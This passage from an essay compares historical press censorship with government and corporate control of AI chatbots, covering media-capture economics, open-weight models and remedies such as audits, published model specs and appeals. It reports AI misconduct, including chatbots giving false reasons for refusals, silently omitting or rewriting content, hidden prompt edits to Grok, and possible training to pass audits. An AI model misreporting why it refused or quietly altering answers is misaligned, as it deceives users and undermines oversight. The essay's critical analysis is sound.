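### Four tests

The label on a rule therefore settles little. Its design says more about whether it governs dangerous abilities or opinions.

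| Question | Closer to press licensing | Closer to a safety rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | an official whom the president can dismiss, or the leading firms | an independent body with its own experts |
| On what criteria? | broad words such as "offensive" or "biased" | published, repeatable tests of dangerous abilities |
| With what appeal? | none, or only to the same office | a prompt hearing before a court |
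| Do incumbents gain? | costs are fixed and the threshold catches small firms | costs rise with a developer's size and the risk of its model |

American law already has a standard for appeals. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court let a state review films before release only if the censor went to court promptly and bore the burden of proving that the First Amendment did not protect the film.

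OMB's buying rules do fairly well on procedure, since the government publishes them and a company that loses a contract can challenge the decision. They do worse on criteria, because "ideological neutrality" is by definition about opinions. Amodei's outline leaves most of these details to Congress, and they matter most for the power to block a release.

The informal system that VandeHei describes performs worst. He reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or withdrawn several. The administration has not explained the secrecy. Outsiders cannot tell whether those decisions concerned cyberattacks or something else, and a developer that wants good relations with the government has little reason to say. In June, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Politico* report that AI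 executives who had supported Trump's deregulation now considered his improvised controls worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

If VandeHei is right, developers already need a kind of permission, so Congress would not be choosing between licensing and a free market when it considers a bill. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would restrict officials as well as companies. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to legislate, though the White House may resist.

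## Why some controls lasted and others were evaded

If Congress passes a licensing law, the companies and users it affects will look for ways around it, as printers and readers did in every older case. The table compares the eight cases. A gate here is a person or body whose refusal could keep a text or an answer from the public. The table omits the Ottoman Empire because there is no good evidence that any sultan banned printing.

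| Case | Who controlled | Gates | Basis | What the reader could see | Main way round | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1557–1695 | Crown and Stationers' Company | one guild, about 20 master printers after 1662 | charter, decrees, statute | the licence, printed in the book | printing without a licence | Parliament let it lapse |
| Roman Index, 1559–1966 | the Church, through local rulers | one list, many rulers | church law | the list, and inked-out lines | Protestant presses, smugglers, reading licences | faded long before Rome ended it |
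| France, to 1789 | royal censors | one office, up to 180 censors | royal permission | the privilege, but not a tacit permission | foreign presses | collapsed with the old government |
| Qing China, from 1773 | the emperor and his officials | one authority, many small publishers | imperial orders | that bans existed, but not their limits | hidden copies, remote printers | faded after 1840 |
| Chinese chatbots, since 2023 | the internet regulator, through developers | one regulator, 611 services by late 2025 | regulations | refusals, but not omissions | foreign models | in force |
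| Grok, since 2025 | xAI and its owner | one company | ownership | some instructions, but not training or search ranking | rival chatbots | continues |
| Google's AI answers | Google | one company | market position | links, but not how Google chose them | ordinary results, other search engines | continues, with new rules in Britain |
| US government and laboratories | officials and a few developers | one government, a few firms | contracts, letters, private requests | published contract rules, but not private requests | other developers | Congress may legislate |

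A control could last a long time without working well. The Index was formally in force for four centuries, but banned books were circulating in Venice again by the seventeenth century. Evasion did not end any of the older controls by itself. It came closest to doing so in England, where the Commons' first reason for dropping the Licensing Act was that it had not served its purpose. The French and Qing systems collapsed along with the governments that ran them.

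How well a control worked while it lasted seems to have depended on whether any supplier was outside the controller's reach, as Swiss printers were for France, and on how many suppliers the controller had to manage inside its borders.

### The price of silence

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, built an economic model of media capture, a government's control of news outlets through payment, favours or threats. In the model, several outlets have proof that a politician is bad at her job or dishonest. Each can publish the proof or accept a payment to keep quiet. Outlets cannot invent stories, and those that publish share the audience equally. A single report informs every voter, and the voters then remove the politician.

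Suppose three outlets have a story that would earn 30 for one outlet publishing alone, or 10 each if all three published. A politician who wants to suppress it has to pay each outlet 30, because an outlet that expects the other two to stay silent could earn that much by publishing. The total is 90, though the story is worth only 30 to the whole industry. Paying only two outlets would be a waste, because the third would inform everyone.

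If staying in office is worth 100 to her, she pays the 90 and the story disappears. With a fourth outlet the price rises to 120, so she pays nobody and they all publish. In general, the government captures the industry when

*n* ≤ *r* / (τ*a*)

where *n* is the number of outlets, *r* is what silence is worth to the politician, *a* is what one outlet would earn by breaking the story alone, and τ is what it costs her to deliver one unit of benefit to an outlet. In the example τ is 1. If bribery laws forced her to spend 2 for every 1 that an outlet received, silence would cost 60 per outlet and she could afford only one.

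Ownership affects τ, the cost of influencing an outlet. Besley and Prat expect state-owned outlets to be the cheapest to influence, and private ones with many shareholders the most expensive. An owner with other businesses is easier to reward because officials can offer a favourable policy instead of a bribe. Until 2003, for example, the FIAT group controlled two of Italy's three leading newspapers and could gain from limits on Asian car imports. Officials have similar opportunities to influence an AI company that sells to the Defense Department.

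Startup costs also matter in the model. If outlets find proof only half the time, the story is worth an expected 15 to the industry. If setting up an outlet costs 3, five outlets can cover their costs, and the politician can't afford to silence them all. If it costs 5, only three can, and she can buy them all. By this reasoning, the high cost of training a leading AI model makes capture easier, even if nobody intends that effect.

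In another version, outlets decide how much to spend on reporting. A few become good at it, and the politician has to pay only those that found the story. Similarly, when officials discussed the encryption weaknesses of December 2026 with OpenAI and Anthropic, the government had only two companies to persuade. Withholding those findings was not capture, because they were dangerous.

Some evidence fits the model. In Peru, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos kept records of his bribes, and he paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians. Besley and Prat compared 88 countries. Where the five largest newspapers held more than 75 per cent of the market, heads of government had been in office for an average of 10.8 years, compared with 5.3 elsewhere. They warn against reading this as cause and effect, because dictators stay in office for a long time and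 also tend to take over newspapers.

### When more outlets do not help

In the model, silencing twice as many outlets costs twice as much. This holds only if the government has to deal with each outlet separately, and AI developers have several things in common that would let it avoid doing so.

If ten chatbots learn from much the same web text, a government that fills the web with its own version of events can influence all ten. The cost is the same whether there are three chatbots or three hundred. Waight and colleagues found Chinese state news in a public training collection, which suggests that this kind of influence can happen without anyone planning it. Chatbots that depend on a single company's search index can also be influenced all at once.

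Developers may also share a regulator. In China, companies bear the cost of complying with the internet regulator's rules, and the regulator does not have to pay the services it registers. But its own work grows with the number of companies, which is one reason rulers have preferred a few large producers.

Threats cost a government less than bribes because it has to punish only the outlets that disobey, rather than pay every outlet that obeys. One severe punishment may keep hundreds of people quiet, as the Qing prosecutions did. Threats fail when too many people ignore them at once. Most English publishers ignored the licensers in the 1660s, and officials could prosecute only a few. If there were only five AI developers, officials could more easily prosecute all those that disobeyed.

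Besley and Prat also assume that one honest report informs everyone. This is reasonable for newspapers, which copy one another's stories, but a chatbot's answer reaches only the person who asked. If four chatbots were equally popular and each person used one, a government that captured two would hide a story from half of those who asked about it, whereas capturing two of four newspapers would hide nothing. A government can therefore gain by paying to capture only some chatbots, although people can still post an honest answer where others will see it.

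Competition can itself create bias. Besley and Prat cite research in which readers prefer news that confirms their beliefs, so adding outlets increases the slant. Chatbot developers compete for users and have a similar reason to flatter them.

### Rival printers before Luther

The early history of printing offers a test of whether competition spreads unwelcome ideas. In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) studied what printers produced in European cities between 1454 and 1600. They used the wording of titles to judge how Protestant or Catholic the religious books printed in German-speaking cities were. Protestant ideas spread further in cities where several printers were competing just before Martin Luther circulated his theses in 1517.

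Dittmar and Seabold measured competition before 1517 because some cities later restricted religious printing, which could itself have changed the number of printers. Cities with more printers might also have been richer or more open to new ideas, so Dittmar and Seabold used the deaths of working printers, which happened more or less by chance. A death tended to bring in new firms and upset local agreements to limit competition. The link between competition and Protestant printing held when they used these deaths to estimate the effect of competition.

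Their explanation is commercial. In a summary published by the London School of Economics, they report that one additional printer lowered book prices in a city by 25 per cent. Printers who could no longer make much money on the usual books looked for new ones to sell, such as Luther's. This happened in places where ordinary people had little political freedom.

The study does not show how printers responded to bribes or threats, so it supports Besley and Prat's model only indirectly. But it suggests that rivals who need customers will supply material an authority dislikes. Musk has promoted Grok partly as a chatbot that says things other chatbots will not.

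Starting a press was far cheaper than training a leading AI model. An early draft of *New Media and Market Structure* (2017) puts the cost of a full set of printing equipment in the mid-1500s at four to ten years of a skilled worker's wages. Even so, close to 40 per cent of the cities with printing had only one firm. Printers could also take on any manuscript someone brought them, whereas rival chatbots are trained on much the same text.

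### Readers who do not look

Competition helps only if people want what the rivals offer. Chen and Yang tested this with 1,800 university students in Beijing in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). They gave a random subset of the students 18 months of free access to a tool for getting round China's internet blocks. Nearly half of those students never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

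For four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students who received the tool to read foreign news. They sent newsletters about foreign news sites, then quizzes with small cash prizes. The quiz answers were in the blocked Chinese edition of *The New York Times*. These students went on reading foreign news after the prizes stopped, and about 23 per cent paid to keep the tool when the experiment ended. The encouraged students also became more sceptical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy.

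What they learned did not spread far. When a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. In a simple simulation based on these results, Chen and Yang found that giving many more students free access would leave censorship intact, because few would look for the news and fewer would pass it on. If every student also received the encouragement, the whole student body would become informed. The participants were young, educated and living in the capital, so the simulation is weak evidence about the rest of China. Chen and Yang could observe news passing only between roommates, so it may have spread further than they measured.

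In a summary by the American Economic Association, Yang said researchers had treated censorship as a matter of supply and neglected demand. "We need to tell people where to look," he said. A chatbot can do this without being asked. Someone who asks a general question about Beijing in 1989 may read about the Tiananmen killings in the reply, much as the students learned from the newsletters. An uncensored chatbot could therefore threaten China's censors more than a tool that opens blocked websites. A censored one could be especially effective at censorship, because its users would never learn there was something to look for.

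The political scientist Margaret Roberts explains how a control can work even when some people evade it. Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts* summarises her argument that China's internet controls, like England's stamp duty on newspapers, rely less on fear than on friction, which she compares to a tax. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell, she also describes flooding, in which governments fill social media with posts that draw attention away from current events. Chen and Yang cite an estimate that about 3 per cent of Chinese internet users regularly bought tools to get round the blocks. Roberts found that people who used such tools were mostly under 36 and educated, spoke English and followed international politics. Friction thus keeps most people away, and those who still get round the blocks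 tend to be the people the government most wants to watch.

Friction, which makes information harder to reach, can fail when people notice it. On 29 September 2014 the Chinese government blocked Instagram to stop pictures of protests in Hong Kong. Many people who had wanted only photographs of pop stars found a way around the block, and then went on to banned political sites. Downloads of tools for getting around blocks also jumped in 2015, when people wanted news of the chemical explosion in Tianjin. Roberts argues that people take a visible ban as a sign that the government has something to hide.

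AI answers can create friction without anyone intending it. When a summary leaves something out, the full account is often on a page linked below it, but few readers open the link. A silent omission also avoids the backlash that the Instagram ban provoked.

### The four premises tested

The opening argument for concern was that people rely on a few intermediaries, that these intermediaries can shape answers without users noticing, that someone has a motive to do so, and that users can't easily leave. The evidence is stronger for some of these premises than for others.

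People rely heavily on Google, but few call chatbots their main source of news. Reliance was also uneven in the past. The Index restricted Italians who could not read Latin the most, so reliance can matter a great deal for one group even when the population as a whole has alternatives.

Hidden control is more typical of the modern cases than of the older ones. English licensers signed their names, and Rome published its list of banned books. Publishers protecting their investments made most of the hidden changes in print, as Le Breton did with the *Encyclopédie*. AI developers can also make hidden changes to protect their investments, and they have far more readers.

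The argument depends less on motive than it seems to, although motive is easy to find whenever a government or owner acted. Readers lost a source when Reddit almost disappeared from ChatGPT's citations, even though there was no sign that anyone wanted to suppress it.

The argument has to account for how easily people can leave. Most users can leave a chatbot more easily than a French reader could buy a forbidden book, but the Beijing students had an easy exit for 18 months and hardly used it. The argument holds if people rarely leave, even when leaving is easy. The harm is then narrower than a general loss of knowledge, because most people would have an incomplete picture while those with the time and interest to look elsewhere would know more.

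The cases provide less evidence about how long a company could maintain such control alone. Governments backed the older controls that lasted for decades. Most of the known edits to Grok lasted for hours or days, but they were crude, and AI companies have had little time to show what a careful edit could do.

### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that a chatbot's answers are private. Buyers of a printed book all had the same text, so they could compare copies and notice what an edition left out. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can find and count deleted social media posts, but that only the user who receives a refusal sees it. A restriction on a chatbot also covers more than a ban on a book. Rome mostly listed authors and titles, whereas a trained refusal can cover a whole subject and extend to tasks such as drafting a letter or translating a leaflet.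 Users can sometimes get round a refusal, though, by rewording the request.

Developers can also change a chatbot's answers for everyone at once. Rome could alter a book already on someone's shelf only if an inquisitor or the owner marked it by hand, and the work went on for decades. A developer can make the equivalent change in an afternoon and undo it just as fast, without destroying any copies. When the Qing bans lost their force, more than four in ten of the banned works were gone. Lifting a run-time control on a chatbot restores the missing answers immediately, though it cannot supply books that authors decided not to write in the meantime.

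Chatbot users stay with a service because it is convenient, whereas English book buyers faced a legal monopoly. Control over chatbot users is weaker because they can leave in a minute, but it also removes a source of opposition, since people seldom campaign against a free service they find useful. The Stationers' prices and bad editions annoyed Locke enough for him to campaign against the Licensing Act, and the Commons' reasons for dropping it were largely complaints about trade.

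Finally, someone who doubts an AI answer can usually search the open web for the original documents, which few readers of a banned book could do. This safeguard depends on people continuing to publish, but AI answers reduce visits to the websites they draw on, and some of those sites have closed.

Brookings' *Gutenberg's message to the AI era* (2024) uses the history of printing to argue that nobody can control AI itself, only its effects. It notes that presses reached every major European city within fifty years, and that more than 8,000 open-source AI models were already available. The English case counts against the printing part of this argument, because the Crown confined printing to four cities until 1695, long after presses had spread across Europe. The number of models is also a poor measure of independence, because many are modified copies of a few originals. Developers have made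 more than 170,000 from Alibaba's Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the autumn 2026 review of open models by the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

### Open-weight models as foreign presses

Open-weight models are the nearest modern equivalent of the presses around France's borders. Their developers cannot recall them once they are released. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies already downloaded will still work. How much open-weight models help people evade controls depends on the models' quality, their cost and who makes them.

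Most estimates put the best open-weight models a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already reached. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Earlier in the year, the research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes tests of hacking ability by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025.

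These figures may be too low. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) reports new tests by the company Artificial Analysis in which Chinese open-weight models lagged further than earlier estimates. Even a one-year gap would hardly matter for most questions about history, law or politics. An older model's lack of recent news is a bigger problem, and fixing it requires web search, which makes the user depend on a search company again.

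Cost limits which of these models individuals can run. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (闫, 2026). At one byte per parameter, it would need 2.8 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times as much as a 32-gigabyte laptop has, so few individuals can run it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, named for its 27 billion parameters, would need about 27 gigabytes, which a powerful home computer can hold, but smaller models generally store less knowledge.

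Most people who want to use a large open-weight model have to rely on a company that hosts it, which is another intermediary. However, any company with enough computers can host the model, so users who distrust one host can switch to another without giving up the model. Moonshot had a commercial reason to allow this, because other companies could serve customers it could not. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

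Hosted open-weight models are also cheap. Hugging Face's review listed a million tokens of output at $4.40 for the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A 700-token answer therefore costs about 0.3 cents from GLM-5.2 and 3.5 cents from Claude Fable 5. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Smuggled books in eighteenth-century France, by contrast, often cost more than permitted ones, so the foreign presses of the time could not always compete on price.

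The main weakness of the comparison is that the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka puts the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind the closed models, almost twice as far behind as the Chinese model Kimi. An American user can turn to a Chinese model when American companies refuse a question, much as French readers turned to Neuchâtel for banned books. But Chinese models may refuse questions about Chinese politics or leave things out of their answers, even in downloaded copies. Other developers have retrained some of these models to answer the suppressed questions.

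Readers in China have the fewest options. The state has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so they would have to get a Western model from somewhere else and find a computer able to run it, which is much more trouble than opening a domestic chatbot. Kimi is a domestic product for them, and its maker, Moonshot, has to obey the Chinese regulator, whereas printers in Neuchâtel answered to the king of Prussia and could ignore the French censors. Moonshot's models are therefore least useful on the subjects that the Chinese government most wants to control.

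## Remedies and their historical precedents

When every good chatbot refuses the same request or leaves out the same facts, users need another supplier or a way to find out what is missing. Schneier on Security's *We Can't Let Big Tech Control Access to Information* warns that corporate priorities will govern access to knowledge if the public cannot "inspect, audit or meaningfully challenge" AI systems. Most of the proposed remedies have precedents in the history of print, though some of those precedents helped censors as well as readers.

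### Publicly funded models

London gained presses once the law stopped limiting their number, but creating more leading AI developers takes money. Switzerland has tried public funding. Two of its universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the language model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. Most makers of open-weight models publish little more than the trained parameters, but the Apertus team also published its code and details of its training data. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on 24 July, and the team plans version 2.0 for 2027.

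The canton of Ticino uses the Swiss AI model Apertus to translate confidential documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts and compare politicians' statements with their later actions. Anyone can use it through a standalone chat service, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports four million downloads, but the project's community lead knows of only about 70 outside deployments.

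A government that pays for a model may want a say in its answers, as the Qianlong Emperor did in the contents of his library. Apertus has some protection against this because outsiders can inspect its training data for government text. Its licence also lets anyone keep using and modifying an old version if a later government interferes with a new one.

The harder objection is that Apertus is not good enough. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that likes the model and works with it, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models. Liip, a Zurich agency, has not used it for clients, partly because its answers stray further from their sources than those of commercial models. Training only on public data that complies with copyright probably lowers its quality somewhat. The project's leaders reply that they never meant to compete with ChatGPT. That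 is fair, but it means Apertus helps institutions more than it helps ordinary users who want to leave a slanted chatbot.

The public model Apertus gave Liip a wrong figure for Zurich's population, partly because the search software had picked an outdated source. A public model that depends on a commercial search index still has a gatekeeper, so access to search may matter as much as building another model. Two American bills, the American Choice and Innovation Online Act and the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, would have stopped Google from favouring its own AI when supplying search results. Both expired, and the Institute for New Economic Thinking article on AI and antitrust suggests that states try next.

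### Published rules and prompts

The 1564 Index came with published rules, some of them vague. The modern counterpart is the model spec, which describes how a developer intends its model to behave. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan counts only two developers that have published one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists the developers that had also published their leading models' system prompts by November 2025.

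| Developer | Rules for behaviour | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | published since 2024 | not published |
| Anthropic | published, most recently in January 2026 | published for its own apps, without the descriptions of tools |
| xAI | not published | published for several Grok products |
| Google, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | not published | not published |

The European Union asks for more disclosure, but to officials rather than the public. Developers that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give the EU's AI Office their rules, their system prompt and a list of topics the model should refuse.

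Published rules let outsiders check whether a company keeps its promises. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to use system messages in ChatGPT to compromise objectivity on purpose. Grok's system prompt of February 2025 would have broken such a promise.

Whether a model follows its rules is partly testable. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test, which uses 596 short conversations to check 225 clauses of its rules. GPT-5 Thinking, itself an OpenAI model, scores each answer from 1 to 7 five times, and a median score of 6 or 7 counts as compliance. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. The conversations were everyday ones, not designed to provoke violations.

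Outsiders have tested whether models follow their makers' rules. Ahmed et al. (2026), in *SpecEval*, checked 16 models from six developers and found consistency gaps of up to 20 per cent, even with each developer's own model as judge. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits Anthropic's document into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, and puts models under pressure over several turns of conversation. In *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, every model tested violated its maker's usage policy, at rates from 2 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 per cent for Grok 4.3.

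These tests can show that a model breaks a published rule but cannot reveal an unpublished one. Willison noticed that when xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, it quoted a line of instructions that had never appeared in its published prompts. Chan suggests hardware-signed attestation, in which the machine running the model produces a signed record of the prompt in use. Anyone could compare that record with the published version, though the check might slow the model down.

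Good marks for following published rules cannot rule out a hidden aim, because an owner who wants slanted answers will not write that down. Chan accepts this, and adds that pressure to score well might tempt developers to make their rules vaguer. Public rules still help because a company that has them must lie to slant its answers secretly, and an employee can report the lie or a consumer regulator can treat it as deception. xAI has given outsiders less to check it against. It promised in May 2025 to stop employees changing prompts without review, but Chan found no measure against such changes in the risk framework the company published that August.

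### Audits that repeat

French censors could check printed proofs against the manuscript they had approved, unless the author submitted a finished book instead of a manuscript, as Mouhy did. AI auditors face a similar problem if they test a version that differs from the one the public uses. They also have to keep testing, because developers can change the public version at any time.

The audit by Dai and colleagues, which repeats its questions every two weeks, is the fullest attempt so far. To be useful, it must distinguish policy changes from chance variation. When GPT-4.1 seemed to refuse more material about abortion in September 2025, the researchers asked it to repeat the Wikipedia article "Abortion" another 100 times. It openly refused 88 times and avoided the task the other 12. It never refused the control article, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out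 of 100, although it had repeated that article in the regular rounds, so a single request can make an inconsistent model look permissive.

Running the audit weekly on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year in fees. Asking every question 100 times would raise that to more than $1 million, and Dai and colleagues report that there is little lasting funding for such work.

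Omissions are harder to count than refusals. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to repeat a text about Taiwan, it wrote a different one that called the island an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 sometimes offered a version with passages removed. The audit leaves such replies out of its refusal rate because finding them took so much reading by hand. Noels and colleagues' method, which compares each answer with what most other models mention, is easier to automate, but it cannot detect a fact that most models leave out.

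Ball and Hackemann want standard tests that work without the developer's help. Existing tests of political bias mostly place a model between left and right in one country, which gives little indication of whether it defers to rulers. The two propose tests that cover many countries, measure authoritarian leanings as well, and change as politics changes. They also want developers to give independent auditors their training data, methods and policies, building on the EU's requirement that developers disclose some of this to the authorities.

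Developers could train a model to do well on a known test and behave differently elsewhere. Auditors can make this harder by keeping some questions secret, replacing them often and asking through ordinary accounts, as the Princeton researchers did with ChatGPT.

### Notice and appeal

Because Rome published its list of banned books, physicians could petition to read a specific one. Venice's printers successfully contested the rules of 1596. Chatbot users find out that something has been withheld only if the model openly refuses, and then they can do little more than submit a feedback form.

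Anthropic has adopted a rule on notice for its model, Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with, even if it cannot say why, so that they can look elsewhere. Businesses that build on Claude cannot switch this off. If an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, for example, Claude should follow the instruction but tell a customer who asks that it cannot discuss the subject. The document also says Claude should not give a watered-down answer without saying so. This is company policy, not a legal right, and Claude does not always follow it. In the Oversight Board's tests, it gave a false account of one refusal.

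A model's stated reason for refusing is generally poor evidence of why it refused. In Dai and colleagues' audit, GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as the reason for about 70 per cent of its refusals. It declined an article on the persecution of the Uyghurs as too long, yet repeated longer articles more than 380 times. Other refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying. A reliable notice would have to come from the filter that blocked the answer and include the rule it applied. A model that learned in training to avoid a subject creates no such record, so notice works best for run-time controls and hardly at all for filtered training data.

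Authors and publishers need a different remedy, since a source can disappear from AI answers without anyone telling its owner. Britain's order lets publishers withdraw from Google's AI summaries, but that does not help a publisher that wants to be included. A body like Meta's Oversight Board could hear appeals and require a company to explain why a website's citations had collapsed, as Reddit's did.

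A panel could not review individual answers for more than a billion users, but it could review rules. One ruling that a model should not refuse a request for an encyclopedia article would apply to everyone who asked. A more serious difficulty is that companies and politicians who want unflattering facts removed may have the most time and money to appeal. A panel could guard against this by hearing only complaints about missing information and sending complaints about false statements to the courts.

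### An archive of past versions

The 1662 Act required English printers to deposit three copies of every new book, which is one reason readers can still check what a book said. Once a developer retires or alters a chatbot, nobody can query the old version. Dai and colleagues faced this problem when they tried to date an older OpenAI filter. They could date it to July 2024 only because other researchers had saved its results, and the filter gave the same results when Dai and colleagues ran the same text through it again.

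OpenAI's public repository holds every version of its rules for its models released since 12 February 2025, so readers can see how the company has changed them. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the February revision stressed "intellectual freedom". But the archive does not show how ChatGPT answered questions that month.

A law modelled on legal deposit could require a developer to give a national library each major version of its model, with the system prompt, filters and search settings. The library would keep each version sealed for some years and then let researchers query it. Running such a model would cost much more than storing it, since even Kimi K3 would fit on a large hard drive.

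Companies would object that a stolen model could be worth billions and that some models are dangerous. Keeping a sealed copy on a machine with no internet connection would reduce these risks but not remove them. The archive would also be incomplete, because many answers depend on web pages and personal histories that no library could store. Libraries could avoid both problems by putting a fixed list of questions to the public product every week and saving the answers instead of the model. But later researchers could then study only the questions that someone had thought to ask. Historians could recover the passages Le Breton cut from the *Encyclopédie* because a volume of proofs survived, though nobody had kept it with their questions in mind.

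### Limits on state pressure

The end of licensing in England and the American rule against prior restraint both stopped officials from demanding approval before publication. They help less when an official makes a private request and a company finds it easier to agree than to sue.

A statute could limit such pressure by defining which parts of a model's behaviour officials may regulate. OpenAI already divides its rules roughly along these lines. Its hard rules, which no user can override, mostly concern physical harm, crime and catastrophic risks. Its defaults cover matters such as tone and objectivity, and apply unless a user or business asks for something else. The statute could let officials test for the dangers that the hard rules address, but forbid them to ask for changes to how a model discusses lawful subjects. It could also require both officials and companies to publish every request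 after a set delay. Chatbot users could then see what officials had asked for, as English readers could see from a printed licence that a book had been officially approved.

The EU's code shows how hard it is to separate oversight of AI models from censorship. Chan points out that developers probably have to monitor only behaviours linked to large-scale risks, such as harmful manipulation, yet they give officials the whole list of topics their models refuse. Officials could use that list to notice that a model refuses too much, or to ask the developer to add another topic.

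Many refusals also have a plausible safety reason. GPT-5 declined to repeat Wikipedia's "History of abortion" because it contained "potentially dangerous procedural details". That could be ordinary medical caution or a political choice. Auditors can tell the two apart by changing the subject while keeping the danger the same, as Liu and colleagues did when they moved a petition from Canada to China. If a model gives doses for other medicines of similar risk, caution about doses does not explain its refusal.

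National law is a limited remedy. Ball and Hackemann warn that developers may apply the strictest country's rules to all their users, because separate versions cost money. They also note that the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering developers to slant their models, but might protect an owner who chooses to do so. A rule against state pressure would therefore not stop an owner like Musk from slanting a model.

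### What alignment researchers could do

Ball and Hackemann address their proposals mainly to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend. They ask for tests and openness to auditors, and they want researchers to discuss in their papers how others might use a method for censorship. Researchers seldom do this now. An analysis of impact statements from NeurIPS 2020, a leading AI conference, found that most were superficial and focused on benefits. The conference that published Ball and Hackemann's paper lets many authors meet its impact statement requirement with one standard sentence.

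They also want schools to teach people that chatbots can withhold and distort information. Short courses help people recognise false news, but unlike a false story, an omission leaves readers nothing to check. The Beijing experiment is better evidence for teaching, because encouragement changed what the students read.

Some people would go further and stop alignment research. They argue that adults should decide for themselves what to read, and that jailbreaks are insurance, like the tools that get round internet blocks. Ball and Hackemann answer that weak safeguards have already contributed to suicides and would help criminals. Others think the danger is exaggerated, since a government can ban a chatbot, as China has done with Western ones. But a ban alerts people to the censorship and can backfire, as the block on Instagram did, while users of an altered chatbot get no such warning.

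### Neutrality as a rule

Asking chatbots to be neutral seems like the simplest remedy, and American regulators once tried a similar approach with broadcasting. From 1949 the Federal Communications Commission required radio and television stations to cover controversial public issues and air opposing views. The Supreme Court upheld this fairness doctrine in 1969 because there were too few frequencies for everyone to have a station. The commission dropped it in 1987 after concluding that stations avoided controversy to stay out of trouble with regulators.

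The 2025 order on federal purchases of AI is the nearest equivalent, though it binds only suppliers to the government. Chan notes that agencies can ask those suppliers what they have done to affect the factual accuracy of answers, which is a reasonable question from a customer. If Congress extended the rule to every chatbot, some office would have to decide which answers were neutral.

Developers already disagree about what neutrality means. Anthropic wants Claude to set out the arguments on abortion but, by default, not to give its own opinion. OpenAI makes objectivity a default that users can explicitly override. Other definitions would give each side equal space or follow the weight of the evidence. These two conflict on questions such as whether second-hand smoke is harmful, where equal space would mislead readers. Evidence also cannot settle whether abortion is wrong. Ball and Hackemann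 conclude that no single model can be fully neutral and that a variety of models is the best available substitute.

A neutrality office could become a licenser without banning anything. A developer that feared a bad rating would avoid the subject, as cautious broadcasters did, and all developers would learn to copy whichever answer had passed. Supporters can reply that a narrow rule avoids this by testing only for equal treatment, such as whether a model that writes a flyer against one party's candidate will write one against the other's. An auditor can check that without deciding who is right. The test works much better for requests for help than for questions of fact, where treating two claims alike may mean getting one of them wrong.

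### Deliberate control and unintended narrowing

The remedies work differently against an owner or official who wants to shape answers than they do when the range of sources shrinks by accident.

| Remedy | Deliberate control | Unintended narrowing | How it could make things worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models | gives users somewhere else to go | helps if the model uses different data and search | the government that pays may want influence |
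| Published rules | exposes broken promises, but not hidden aims | little effect | developers may write vaguer rules |
| Repeated audits | good for refusals, weaker for omissions | good, if auditors also track sources | developers may train for the test and give similar answers |
| Notice and appeal | good for filters, poor for training | tells publishers when they have dropped out | powerful people may use appeals to remove criticism |
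| Version archive | provides evidence afterwards | shows gradual change | a thief could steal a model |
| Limits on state pressure | restrains governments, but not owners | no effect | a badly drawn rule could block real safety measures |
| Neutrality rule | may catch an open slant | probably makes it worse | the office that defines neutrality becomes a gate |

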